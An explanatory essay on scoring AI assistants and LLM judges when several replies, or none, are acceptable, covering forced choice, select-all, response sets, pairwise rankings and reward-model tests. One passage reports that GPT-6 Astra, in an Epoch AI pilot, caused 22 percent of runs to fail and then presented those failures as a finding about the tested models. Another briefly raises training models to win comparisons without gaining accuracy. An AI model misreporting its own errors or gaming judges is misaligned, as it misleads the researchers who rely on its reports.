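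The ratings support Clarke and colleagues' conclusion that One For All was on par with people at choosing a reply, but not very firmly. Only about 96 questions contributed to the comparison, so a true difference of three percentage points would not be surprising. The workers may also have been generous, since more than a third of the disagreements were about cars, where the crowd had almost always preferred Adasa. But they can't have accepted everything, because picking an assistant at random would have returned a refusal 43 percent of the time, and Clarke and colleagues note that many of the poorly rated replies were refusals.

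The 19 participants in the laboratory test, who asked their own questions, were less satisfied, judging that One For All had handled 71 percent of their requests correctly. The figures aren't directly comparable because the questions were different, but a participant who wanted something specific could tell whether they had received it, while the workers could only judge how well a reply suited someone else's question.

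### When no reply is good enough

A forced choice also produces a winner when every reply is bad. For seven of the 320 questions (2.19 percent), the crowd chose a reply that declined to help. A system that returned the same refusal earned full credit, even though the refusal did not help the user.

On at least two of the seven questions where the crowd chose a refusal, some assistant had attempted an answer. One For All returned a refusal 12 times, and in seven of those cases another assistant had given a proper answer, so all four assistants declined on at most five questions. Where the crowd chose a refusal over an attempted answer, it may have preferred "I'm not sure" to something irrelevant. The same figures contradict Clarke and colleagues' statement that most of One For All's refusals occurred because no assistant had anything else to offer.

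Refusals were only part of the problem. In the second round, the crowd's choices received 116 ratings below acceptable. The seven refusals had three ratings each, so they account for at most 21 of these. The other 95 or more went to chosen responses that attempted an answer.

Vote splitting can make these cases worse. Suppose that three assistants decline to answer the question about rain in Leeds and the fourth gives a forecast for Bristol. If 60 percent of workers prefer an honest refusal but divide evenly among the three, each refusal gets 20 percent of the votes and the Bristol forecast gets 40. With five workers, the forecast wins a majority and becomes the gold label 32 percent of the time, while one of the three refusals does so only 17 percent of the time.

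Choosing one best response tends to make a good system's score too low when questions have several good replies. It can also make a system look more useful than it is when questions have no good reply. If one question in ten has no acceptable reply, a system that always matches the crowd will score 100 percent and still fail one user in ten. A more cautious system that told those users it had no good answer would score at most 90 percent.

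The best of several responses can still fall short of what a job requires. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, had met that standard on any task. If judges had only picked the best of the six results for each task, every task would have had a winner, and the votes would not have shown that all six results were below the standard.

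In an earlier round in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the items on the grading lists. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failure because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

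This kind of grading takes much more work than a vote, and the result depends on which tasks are in the test. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is less sweeping if researchers remove tasks that models can already do.

Evaluators can also use good human work as the standard for each result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which judges compare an AI's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's work on the same projects. Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. Fable 5 was clearly the best of the three but still fell short on about five projects in six. Unlike shares of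 a gold label, these scores can all rise together. All three models exceeded 2.5 percent, the best score when the test first appeared.

### What a forced choice does well

A forced choice can reveal preferences that ratings miss. Most workers would presumably give both versions of the full date the highest rating, so the average ratings would be nearly equal. If 60 percent of them prefer one wording when they have to choose, about 200 independent votes are enough to detect that preference four times out of five at the usual 95 percent level. This preference would matter to a developer who has to settle on one wording for millions of users. A forced choice also doesn't require workers to agree on what "good" means, whereas one person's 4 on a rating scale may be another's 3.

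These advantages come from the vote counts. A count of 120 to 80 shows a modest preference, but a gold label on each question marks the majority's choice as right and the other as wrong. A researcher who wants to measure small differences in taste should therefore report the counts.

Clarke and colleagues allowed only one choice for a different reason. They wanted to give people the same decision to make as One For All. This is a fair way to compare a program with people, but it doesn't mean that only one reply is correct. Two replies can give different correct dates and serve the user equally well.

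The single choice was useful in the second round, however. Because the crowd and One For All had each picked one reply per question, the researchers could rate both sets of picks on the same scale. The crowd's picks could also be rated poor, and One For All came within one percentage point of the crowd. When the researchers used the crowd's picks as an answer key, One For All appeared to be wrong 30 percent of the time.

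## Why forced choices cannot be corrected afterwards

A researcher who has already paid for 1,600 forced choices might hope to work out from the votes which other replies the workers would have accepted. A three-to-two split between two correct dates, for instance, seems to hint that both were fine. But the vote would look the same if three workers accepted only one date and two accepted only the other. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that votes alone cannot separate such cases. (This is the final version of the paper that supplied the term *response set*.)

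### An equation for the votes

The proof covers any choice among fixed options, and a yes/no question is the simplest case. Suppose an assistant replies "As I said, it will rain", and a researcher asks people whether the reply is rude. Some will say yes, some will say no, and some will think either answer is reasonable because they can't hear the tone of voice or because "rude" has no exact definition. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a forerunner of the 2025 paper, calls missing context *ambiguity* and a loosely defined concept *vagueness*. Either can leave a question without a single correct answer.

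Suppose 20 percent of raters accept only "yes", 50 percent accept only "no", and 30 percent accept both. Guerdan and colleagues call this distribution of response sets θ (theta). If the form allows only one answer, the people who accept both have to choose. A table called *F* contains the chance that a person with a given response set picks each option. Here, the people who accept both choose evenly:

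| Response set | Share of raters (θ) | Chance of picking "yes" (*F*) | Chance of picking "no" (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Only "no" | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The votes, *O*, follow from multiplying each share by the chance next to it and adding up:

*O* = *F*θ

"Yes" gets 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 percent of the votes, and "no" gets 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 percent. The researcher sees only these two numbers and wants to know θ. But other response sets produce the same votes:

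| Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Votes for "yes" | Votes for "no" | Everyone who accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 65% | 70% |

The share of people who would accept "rude" as a description of the reply could therefore be 35 percent or 70 percent. The range is wider if the researcher doesn't know how people choose when they accept both answers. Everyone might accept both and pick "yes" 35 percent of the time, in which case the share is 100 percent.

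Collecting 5,000 votes instead of five would estimate the 35 percent more precisely, but it can't show which row of the table is correct, because every row predicts exactly 35 percent. Keeping the vote shares instead of a majority label doesn't help either, because the shares show that raters were divided but not whether they rejected each other's answer or had little preference between the two.

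Forced-choice votes provide too few equations to recover the share of raters with each response set. With two candidate responses, the vote shares add up to 100 percent, so they provide one independent number, but the shares of the three possible response sets involve two unknowns. With four candidates, the votes provide three independent numbers, but the 15 possible response sets involve 14 unknowns. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the votes determine the response sets only when every possible response set contains exactly one option. They call such a task *fully specified*.

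Anyone who votes "yes" on a yes/no question presumably accepts that answer, so the "yes" votes give a minimum for how many workers accept it. Votes for the best of several replies don't give a minimum for how many workers accept the chosen reply, because a worker who dislikes all of them still has to pick one.

### Choosing a judge by the wrong votes

This loss of information matters most when an evaluator uses human votes to choose an LLM judge. Like the voters, the judge must pick one answer even when it would accept two, and it may pick differently than they do.

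Suppose an evaluator compares two judges, J and K, by asking each about the rude reply many times, since a model's answers vary. J has the same response sets as people but always picks "yes" when it accepts both answers. K never accepts both. It accepts only "yes" 35 percent of the time and only "no" 65 percent of the time.

| | Picks "yes" | Picks "no" | Accepts "yes" | Accepts "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
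| People | 35% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge J | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge K | 35% | 65% | 35% | 65% |

K matches the human votes perfectly and J is off by 15 percentage points on each option, so any test that compares votes will favor K. But J matches perfectly on what people accept, and K is off by 15 points. Suppose the evaluator wants software to hide every reply that at least 40 percent of people could reasonably call rude. It should hide this reply, because 50 percent of people accept "yes". J would hide it, but K would let it through.

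Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing the last two columns instead. Their *multi-label* measure squares the difference between the judge and people on each option, adds up the squares for each item, and averages these sums over all items. J's error on this item is 0, and K's is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

A judge that scores better on votes does not necessarily score better on acceptability. Guerdan and colleagues prove that two measures are certain to rank all judges the same way only if one is an increasing function of the other, as Fahrenheit is of Celsius. No such function exists here, because a third judge that has people's response sets and chooses evenly when it accepts both would produce the same votes as K but have a multi-label error of 0 instead of 0.045. The theorem establishes that the rankings can conflict, but not how often they do or how much harm results.

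### What happened on 11 rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. Every item had at least three human ratings. The researchers gave the models each task in two forms, one requiring a single choice and the other asking for every reasonable answer, and sampled each model ten times per item.

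People had answered only in the forced-choice form, so nobody knew their response sets. The researchers simulated them with a single number, β (beta), which is the chance that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the rude reply, the share of people who accept "yes" is

0.35 + 0.65β.

Setting β to 0, 0.23 and 0.54 gives the 35, 50 and 70 percent, respectively, in the table of response sets. The researchers could estimate β for the models, which had answered in both forms. For people, they tried values within the range they found for the models.

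For each value of β, they picked the judge that agreed best with people according to one measure, then tested it on two tasks. One was filtering, where a judge should make the same decisions as people about what to hide. The other was estimating prevalence, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are toxic.

The models settled doubtful cases very differently. On the fluency of summaries, their β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. If two judges both chose the positive option in 35 percent of their forced votes on an item, a judge with a β of 0.1 would accept that option about 42 percent of the time, and a judge with a β of 0.53 would accept it about 69 percent of the time.

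Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by the multi-label measure, which picked better judges than any other agreement measure at every value of β. In one example in Guerdan and colleagues' software documentation, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth when judges were compared on forced choices.

Measures that compare a judge with the majority's pick did poorly even when β was small. Comparing vote shares worked better. The most successful of these measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for human vote shares *h* and a judge's vote shares *j* is

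Σ *h* ln(*h*/*j*),

summed over the options. It penalizes a judge heavily for almost never choosing something that people often choose. It did nearly as well as the multi-label measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Vote shares are therefore a reasonable substitute for response sets when few people would accept a second answer.

Forced choices did no harm on some tasks. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices was also the best at estimating prevalence. On the fluency of summaries, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of vote shares, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Both results had β at 0 for people, so the simulated people never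 accepted more than one answer. The error on fluency arose because the models did.

The contrast between these two tasks is less clear than it looks, because the researchers measured agreement differently for each. For fluency, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the judge's and the people's distributions swapped, a version they advise against. An evaluator who followed their advice might have avoided the 28-point error.

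The simulation is the main reason for caution about all these results. The votes were real, but a formula generated the human response sets, so the experiment shows how much harm forced choices would do if people's β were as high as the models', not how much they do in practice. The simulation also gave every item in a task the same β, although some replies are plainly rude or plainly polite and others are debatable.

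The multi-label measure also had an advantage because the researchers defined success at both jobs by what people would accept. That is the right standard for a filter meant to catch anything a good share of people could reasonably call rude. An evaluator who only wants a model to predict which single answer most people will pick should still compare forced choices. The models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so the 31 percent figure may not apply to current judges, but the equation does not depend on the model.

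### What 100 double answers can repair

The simplest remedy is to change the form before anyone votes. If the form offers "yes", "no" and a clearly defined "either is reasonable", each response set has its own option. The votes on the rude reply would then be 20, 50 and 30 percent, which equals θ. Four candidate responses would need at least 15 options, so select-all is easier in that case.

If the forced choices already exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting about 100 ratings in which each rater picks one answer and also marks every answer they find reasonable. Suppose 65 of 100 raters pick "no", and 15 of those 65 also mark "yes". The estimate of β, the share of people picking "no" who also find "yes" reasonable, is then 15/65, or 0.23. If 65 percent of the old votes were also "no", the estimated share of people who accept "yes" is 35 + 0.23 × 65, or about 50 percent.

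In effect, this estimates *F* in reverse, from the option a person picked to the response set they probably had. With 65 independent "no" votes, the standard 95 percent interval for β is 0.13 to 0.33, which puts the share who accept "yes" between 43 and 57 percent. The votes alone allowed anything from 35 to 100 percent, so 100 extra ratings narrow the range from 65 percentage points to about 14.

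In the experiment, the multi-label measure did almost as well with *F* estimated from 100 pairs as with the true *F*. But those pairs must also have come from the simulation, which used the same β for every item. Real items would be harder to correct because β can vary between them. For example, two replies might both get 35 percent "yes" votes, but with a β of 0 for the first and 0.54 for the second, so that 35 percent of people accept "yes" for the first and 70 percent for the second. Correcting with the average β would give 52.5 percent for both. The average would be right, which is enough for estimating prevalence, but software that hides every reply above 40 percent would wrongly hide the first, which only 35 percent of people could call rude.

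The correction is also less useful for a study like Clarke and colleagues', where the options differ from question to question. Researchers could learn from a hundred double answers how often workers accept more than one reply, but not whether Google Assistant's answer to a particular question about the date was acceptable but lost.

An evaluator who can't collect new ratings can still try several values of β and see whether the same judge wins each time. If it does, the choice of judge doesn't depend on the missing information. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* takes a similar approach and gives a range for a system's performance instead of a single score. When trying several values isn't practical either, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing vote shares. However, their paper recommends the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while their software documentation recommends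 the related Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Raters also make mistakes when they mark several answers. Guerdan and colleagues add a table of errors, *E*, to the full equation,

*O* = *FE*θ,

and argue in the documentation that even hasty response sets are good enough for ranking judges, because the errors affect only the human side of the comparison. That can't hold for errors of every size. If carelessness lowered the measured share of people who accept "yes" from 50 to 40 percent, a judge that accepts "yes" 40 percent of the time would beat one that correctly does so 50 percent of the time.

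### When both answers are right or both are wrong

Forced choices can still rank systems well when a researcher pools thousands of them. Suppose model X answers 80 percent of questions correctly and model Y 70 percent, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on 56 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 6 percent, so a judge can't use correctness to choose between them on 62 percent. X alone is right on 24 percent and Y alone on 14 percent. If the judge always recognizes the only right answer and otherwise picks at random, X wins 24 + 31 = 55 percent of the comparisons and correctly ranks first. Y could overtake X only by winning more than about 58 percent of the comparisons in which both are right or both are wrong.

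Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested how language models behave on such pairs. They took five collections of questions with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science, and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions. Between 10 and 27 models answered each collection. A judge model without the answer key then compared two answers to the same question and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. They converted these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, and compared that ranking with one based on accuracy.

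In almost 58 percent of the answer pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. The ranking from all the pairs was still close to the ranking by accuracy. Remeli and Hardt compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.80, so on average 90 percent of the model pairs were in the same order.

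When the researchers kept only the comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong, tau fell to 0.68, which means agreement on 84 percent of the model pairs. Choosing at random would have given about 50 percent. The more accurate model therefore tended to win even when its answer was no more correct than the other model's.

One reason is that some models don't stop after their final answer but repeat parts of it, a fault the researchers call *echo*. Answers with echo were correct less often, and judges liked them less. To test whether echo itself influenced the choice, the researchers added it to one answer in each of 500 pairs, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. Without added echo, o3 preferred answer A 65 percent of the time. With echo added to A, the figure fell to 29 percent, and with echo added to B, it rose to 81 percent.

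When one answer was right and the other wrong, moving the echo from B to A lowered A's share by only 7 points. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness in such cases. But the 95 percent interval runs from a drop of 21 points to a rise of 6, so echo may still have some influence.

A judge can put most model pairs in the correct order even if it can answer few of the questions itself. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the judge gpt-oss-20b got only 4.9 percent right, but its pooled comparisons put 80 percent of the model pairs in the correct order. When it marked each answer separately as right or wrong, only 61.8 percent of the pairs were in the correct order. Comparing answers also worked better for two of the other three weak judges. With o3, which got 59.3 percent of the questions right, the two methods worked about equally well.

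These results are compatible with Guerdan and colleagues' because the two concern different uses of a forced choice. If two answers are both correct and o3 picks the one without echo, the choice gives some evidence about which model is better overall, since models that echo tend to be less accurate. But using the same choice as the gold label for that question would mark a correct answer as wrong.

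Echo is a useful clue only while weaker models echo more. If all the models stopped cleanly, the judge would have to rely on another cue, such as length or tone, which might not be related to accuracy. A developer could also train a model to win comparisons without making it more accurate, a possibility that Remeli and Hardt did not test. Their judges were all language models, and their questions all had checkable answers. Whether pooled choices also favor the more accurate assistant in open conversation is unknown, because there is no answer key to check the ranking against.

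## Letting workers accept several responses

When a form lets workers mark every response they find acceptable, they can vote for two correct dates instead of choosing between them. Liu and colleagues tested both select-all and forced choice in live conversations. Their assistants were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so which one won hardly matters today. The study is still useful because it measures how much the instructions changed the scores.

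### The same models under different instructions

Three of the four models had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and differed in the conversations used for the last stage of their training. The fourth was a copy of the first with only 345 million parameters. A worker wrote a message, saw responses from two or four of the models, and followed one of three instructions throughout the conversation:

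- Choose the best response, even if none is good.
- Mark every appropriate response, or none. If the worker marks none, the conversation continues from a response picked at random.
- Mark every appropriate response, or none. A worker who marks none has to write a better one.

After removing careless work and all the opening greetings, the researchers had 1,037 conversations with 10,043 turns, where a turn is one message and the responses to it. The table shows how often workers chose or marked each response when the first model, the baseline, was compared with each of the others.

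| Rival of the baseline | Forced choice | Select-all, random response if none | Select-all, written response if none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Topical Chat | 62% to 38% | 58% to 48% | 58% to 46% |
| Model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 62% to 38% | 57% to 51% | 54% to 48% |
| Smaller copy of the baseline | 61% to 39% | 57% to 45% | 57% to 45% |

The Wikipedia model trailed the baseline by 24 points under forced choice but by only 6 under select-all, a gap that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues warn that forced choice can exaggerate a difference when two responses are equally good or bad.

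Breaking ties is not enough to explain such a large change, however. With the random fallback, workers marked only the baseline's response on 43 percent of turns, only the Wikipedia model's on 37 percent, both on 14 percent and neither on 6 percent. If a forced choice split the last two groups evenly, the baseline would win 53 to 47. To reach 62 to 38, it would have to win 95 percent of those turns, which could happen only if workers who judged two responses equally acceptable, or equally bad, nearly always slightly preferred the baseline's.

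Chance probably explains part of the gap. The forced choices came from 198 turns in 21 conversations, so the 95 percent interval for the baseline's 62 percent is 55 to 69, and it would be wider if each worker had consistent tastes. When other workers chose the best of four responses, the same two models received 28 and 27 percent of the votes. Forced choice produced the larger gap for all three pairs, so it may well exaggerate differences, though probably not by a factor of four in most cases.

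### What the extra marks cost

Liu and colleagues calculated how many turns a researcher needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 95 percent confidence level.

| Models compared | Forced choice | Select-all |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 196 turns | 667 turns |
| Four | 430 turns | 445 turns |

With two models, select-all appears to cost more than three times as much. But the 10 points don't mean the same thing in both columns. If *g* is the gap between the two models and *D* is the share of turns on which a worker favors exactly one response, the number of turns is roughly

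*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D*/*g*²,

where 1.96 comes from the 95 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Under forced choice, *D* is 1. The figure of 196 turns corresponds to *g* = 0.2, a split of 60 to 40, which is 10 points from an even split but a gap of 20 points between the models. The figure of 667 corresponds to *g* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.85. To detect a 10-point gap with forced choice, a split of 55 to 45, would take 784 turns, so select-all is slightly cheaper when the gap is the same.

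Forced choice saves money only if it widens the gap, as it did in this experiment. Even then it saves little, because 667 turns cost at most $70, not counting discarded work. A conversation of about ten turns cost between $0.60 and $1.

With four models, forced choice and select-all need nearly the same number of turns, but select-all supports more conclusions. The test that Liu and colleagues used for forced choices can establish only that the models are not all equally good. With select-all, they could also compare each of the six pairs. Over about 900 turns for each version of select-all, the baseline beat the Topical Chat model and a smaller copy of itself, and the other four comparisons were inconclusive. The four models ranked in the same order under all three instructions.

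### Why the test has to be paired

The same worker judges all the responses on each turn, so the marks are not independent. Workers marked one model's response on 57 percent of turns and another's on 51 percent. If the marks were independent, workers would have marked both responses on 29 percent of turns. They marked both on 14 percent, because a worker who liked one response tended to leave the other blank.

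McNemar's test allows for this in the same way as the coin-toss comparison of One For All with single assistants, by using only the turns on which the worker marked exactly one of the two responses. If *b* of these turns favor one model and *c* favor the other, the test computes

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*),

and a result above 3.84 meets the usual 95 percent level. For the baseline and the Wikipedia model with the random fallback, *b* is about 289 and *c* about 248, which gives a result of about 3. A test that treated the marks as coming from two separate groups of workers would give about 4.9, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the baseline was better. The error can also go the other way. If lenient workers mark both responses and strict workers mark neither, an unpaired test can miss a real difference. For more than two models, Cochran's Q test applies the same idea.

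### Nineteen assistants and several correct responses

In *One Agent To Rule Them All*, Clarke and colleagues sent 5,550 questions on 37 subjects to 19 assistants, including Alexa, Google Assistant, a coffee shop's bot and a bot about Covid-19, and collected 105,450 responses. Five workers per question voted for the responses that answered it best, and every response with at least three votes counted as correct in the answer key.

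The scores confirm that workers could mark more than one response. When the researchers compared only the four largest assistants, Google Assistant was correct on 52 percent of the questions, Alexa on 49, Houndify on 35 and Adasa on 4, which adds up to 140 percent. If each of the five workers had only one vote per question, only one response could get a three-vote majority, so the total could not exceed 100 percent.

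About 35 percent of the questions had no correct response. Clarke and colleagues describe these as cases in which no assistant achieved agreement among the workers, but that could happen either because all 19 responses were bad or because several were good and the workers marked different ones. Suppose that four responses are good but that workers tire of reading, so each worker marks any particular good response only 30 percent of the time. If the marks are independent, a good response has a 16 percent chance of getting the three marks it needs, and the chance that none of the four does is 49 percent. In that case, the answer key would treat the question the same as one that all 19 assistants had declined to answer.

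The vote counts could help separate the two cases, since four responses with two marks each look different from 19 responses with none. A "none of these" box would also show whether a worker rejected every response or skipped the question.

The distinction affects how useful the system appears. Clarke and colleagues' best program chose a correct response for about 991 of the 1,186 test questions that had one, or 84 percent. If the 664 questions they left out had no good response, a user would have received a good answer to 54 percent of all 1,850 questions. If all 664 had good responses and the program always found one, that would rise to 89 percent.

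### Scoring a pick against a set

With several correct responses per question, a pick counts if it matches any of them. If *G*ᵢ is the set of correct responses to question *i*, the score is

(number of questions on which the pick is in *G*ᵢ)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of questions. When every set contains one response, this is the ordinary agreement score. With larger sets, a system that always returns a good response scores 100 percent however many good ones there are, which removes the ceiling that a single gold label imposes.

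Accepting several responses also makes guessing easier. Someone who picked at random among the four largest assistants in the 2022 dataset would be correct 35 percent of the time, because the four scores average 35. With one gold label per question, the same guesser would score 25 percent. A researcher who switches to the new rule should also report the score for random picks, since part of any improvement comes from the rule.

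*Weakly-Supervised Neural Response Selection from an Ensemble of Task-Specialised Dialogue Agents* (Saeed, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used this rule to test a program that chose among seven Japanese-speaking dialogue agents. Two evaluators labeled the responses and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. In one conversation, the agents were asked whether an all-you-can-eat restaurant was worth the price, and they replied "Yes I do", "Yes, that's correct" and "Not really". The evaluator accepted all three because any of them could be an honest answer, even though the last contradicts the other two.

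When the evaluator accepted none of the agents' responses, the researchers added an answer that a person had written earlier and counted it as correct. They reasoned that a program should not lose points for failing to find a good response where none existed. This is a fair test of choosing, but a deployed system has no such answer to choose, so the score overstates how often users would get a good reply. The added answer may also have been easy to pick, because the researchers had trained their program to score human-written answers above the agents' responses. The program's best version scored 65 percent, compared with 40 percent for a simpler method that picked the response most similar to the question.

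Another solution is to let the system decline to choose, and to count declining as correct only when no response is acceptable. This is closer to what a cautious assistant would do, and nobody has to write extra answers.

### Scoring models when many answers are right

Counting a match with any correct response shows whether a system's first choice is good, but not how it rates the other good responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test for this called Ties. Reward models give each response a numerical score. Ties has 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

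The score for Ties combines two requirements:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
2. The gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

Suppose two reward models score four answers to the rainbow question:

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Lowest correct minus brown | Highest minus lowest correct |
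|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Both models meet the first requirement, but only Model 1 meets the second. This matters because developers use such scores to train assistants. An assistant trained with Model 2 would gain 1 point by changing its answer from brown to violet and another 5 by changing from violet to red, so it would learn mainly to say "red". With Model 1, most of the reward comes from being correct.

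Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores on Ties ranged from 67 to 91 percent. The model with the best overall score got 81 percent on Ties, less than several models that ranked below it overall. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

A test can't measure this if the judge only names the best response. Some Ties questions have more than 20 answers, and the software requires a separate rating for each, according to the benchmark's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Researchers whose methods require one correct response sometimes leave out the Ties questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped all 102 because they did not fit its evaluation setting, and kept the other 1,763 questions.

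Ties is easier to score than a conversation because nobody disputes that violet is in the rainbow and brown is not. For open questions, an evaluator would first have to find out which responses people accept, and the results depend on how the form presents the question.

### Acceptable responses that workers leave blank

Workers in Liu and colleagues' experiment could mark several responses but rarely did. When shown two responses, they marked exactly one on 80 to 90 percent of turns. When shown four, they marked an average of 1.3 per turn with the random fallback and 1.1 if marking none meant writing a response.

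Workers also accepted the same models' responses less often when they saw more responses at once. They accepted a model's response on 83 to 94 percent of turns when they saw it alone, 45 to 58 percent when they saw two responses, and 25 to 37 percent when they saw four. The single-response figures are probably too high, because the researchers couldn't filter out workers who accepted everything, and the smallest model got the highest score. Still, many workers apparently took "appropriate" to mean "among the better ones here". The paper itself describes the instruction both as selecting all the appropriate responses and as selecting all the best ones. The acceptance rate under select-all therefore doesn't measure absolute quality, and researchers can't compare it between studies that show different numbers of responses.

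Survey researchers have studied this problem with checklists. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) gave students at Washington State University either a list and asked them to check everything that applied, or the same list with a yes/no question for each item. (Survey researchers call the yes/no format "forced choice", although respondents can say yes to more than one item.) Students checked an average of 4.1 items and said yes to an average of 5.0. The yes/no questions took two and a half times as long.

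Stopping early seems to be the main reason for the difference. Students who spent longer than average on a checklist marked 5.6 items, while the others marked 3.7. On eight of the ten lists that the researchers also showed in reverse order, the faster students were more likely to check an item when it was among the first three than among the last three. Showing responses in random order spreads this disadvantage evenly across the assistants, but it doesn't recover the marks lost when workers stop early.

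Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, found the same pattern among 4,581 American adults. They asked about unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home or being overcharged by a mechanic. On average, the share answering "yes" to an item was 8 percentage points higher than the share checking it on a list. For example, 63 percent said yes when asked whether they or a family member had lost a job and struggled to find another, but only 51 percent checked that item. The order of the items from most to least common was almost identical in both formats.

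An 8-point drop in acceptance can change which responses an answer key counts as acceptable. If 55 percent of workers would accept a response when asked about it directly, but only 47 percent would mark it on a list, its chance of getting at least three of five votes falls from 59 percent to 44 percent.

The effect on judgments of assistants could be larger, because whether a response is "acceptable" is less definite than whether someone has lost a job. When the Pew Research Center asked people which traits described them, 78 percent said yes to "honor and duty are my core values," but only 44 percent checked it on a list. Its rank among the traits also fell, from second to fourth.

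More "yes" answers are not necessarily more accurate. Lau and Kennedy had good reason to trust the higher figures because people are more likely to hide an embarrassing experience than to invent one. Workers have no such embarrassment about approving a weather forecast, and they might say yes to a poor response out of politeness or habit. Smyth and colleagues tested for this tendency by adding a neutral or "don't know" option to two questions. The added option did not reduce "yes" answers, which suggests that undecided students had not been saying yes just to be agreeable.

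Other researchers consider the problem minor. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reviewed the student surveys and concluded that the differences were statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* notes that earlier researchers had not considered whether the yes/no questions appeared in a grid or one after another, which might also affect the answers.

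Yes/no questions have another advantage, whatever the size of the effect. According to Smyth and colleagues, a blank on a checklist can mean that the item doesn't apply, that the person is undecided, or that they overlooked it. A "no" is an actual judgment. With four candidate responses, answering takes only four clicks, and most of the time goes into reading, which a careful worker has to do anyway. With 19 responses, as in Clarke and colleagues' dataset, the format would be tiring, and it might be better to show each worker only some of them.

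### Where workers draw the line

Even workers who read everything have different standards. A strict worker may reject a forecast that omits the temperature, while a lenient one may accept any response about the right city. When Liu and colleagues had a few experts judge 60 of the select-all conversations again, the experts' agreement with the original workers was only moderate, between 0.44 and 0.51.

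The evaluator also has to decide how many marks make a response correct. Suppose half of all workers would accept a response. If five workers judge it, it has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one mark, a 50 percent chance of getting at least three, and a 3 percent chance of getting all five. Requiring one mark therefore makes the answer key lenient and requiring five makes it very strict, although the workers' opinions are the same. The right number depends on the purpose. A system that gives medical information should probably satisfy nearly everyone, while pleasing half of users can be enough for a chatbot that suggests films. Researchers who publish the counts let readers apply their own cutoff.

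A mark also doesn't show how much a worker likes a response. If all five workers accept two wordings of the same date, select-all records a tie, even if four of them prefer the first. Asking workers to mark every acceptable response and then name a favorite would record both acceptability and preference. Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting a similar pair of answers when checking LLM judges.

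### Approval voting and ratings

In *approval voting*, each voter approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. It has the same form as select-all, but its purpose is to find one winner instead of a set of acceptable responses.

Letting workers accept several responses largely keeps near-copies from splitting the vote. In the example of two full dates and "Friday.", the 60 percent of workers who like full dates can approve both versions, so each can receive all of their votes. This helps less the more often workers mark only one response anyway, as they usually did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

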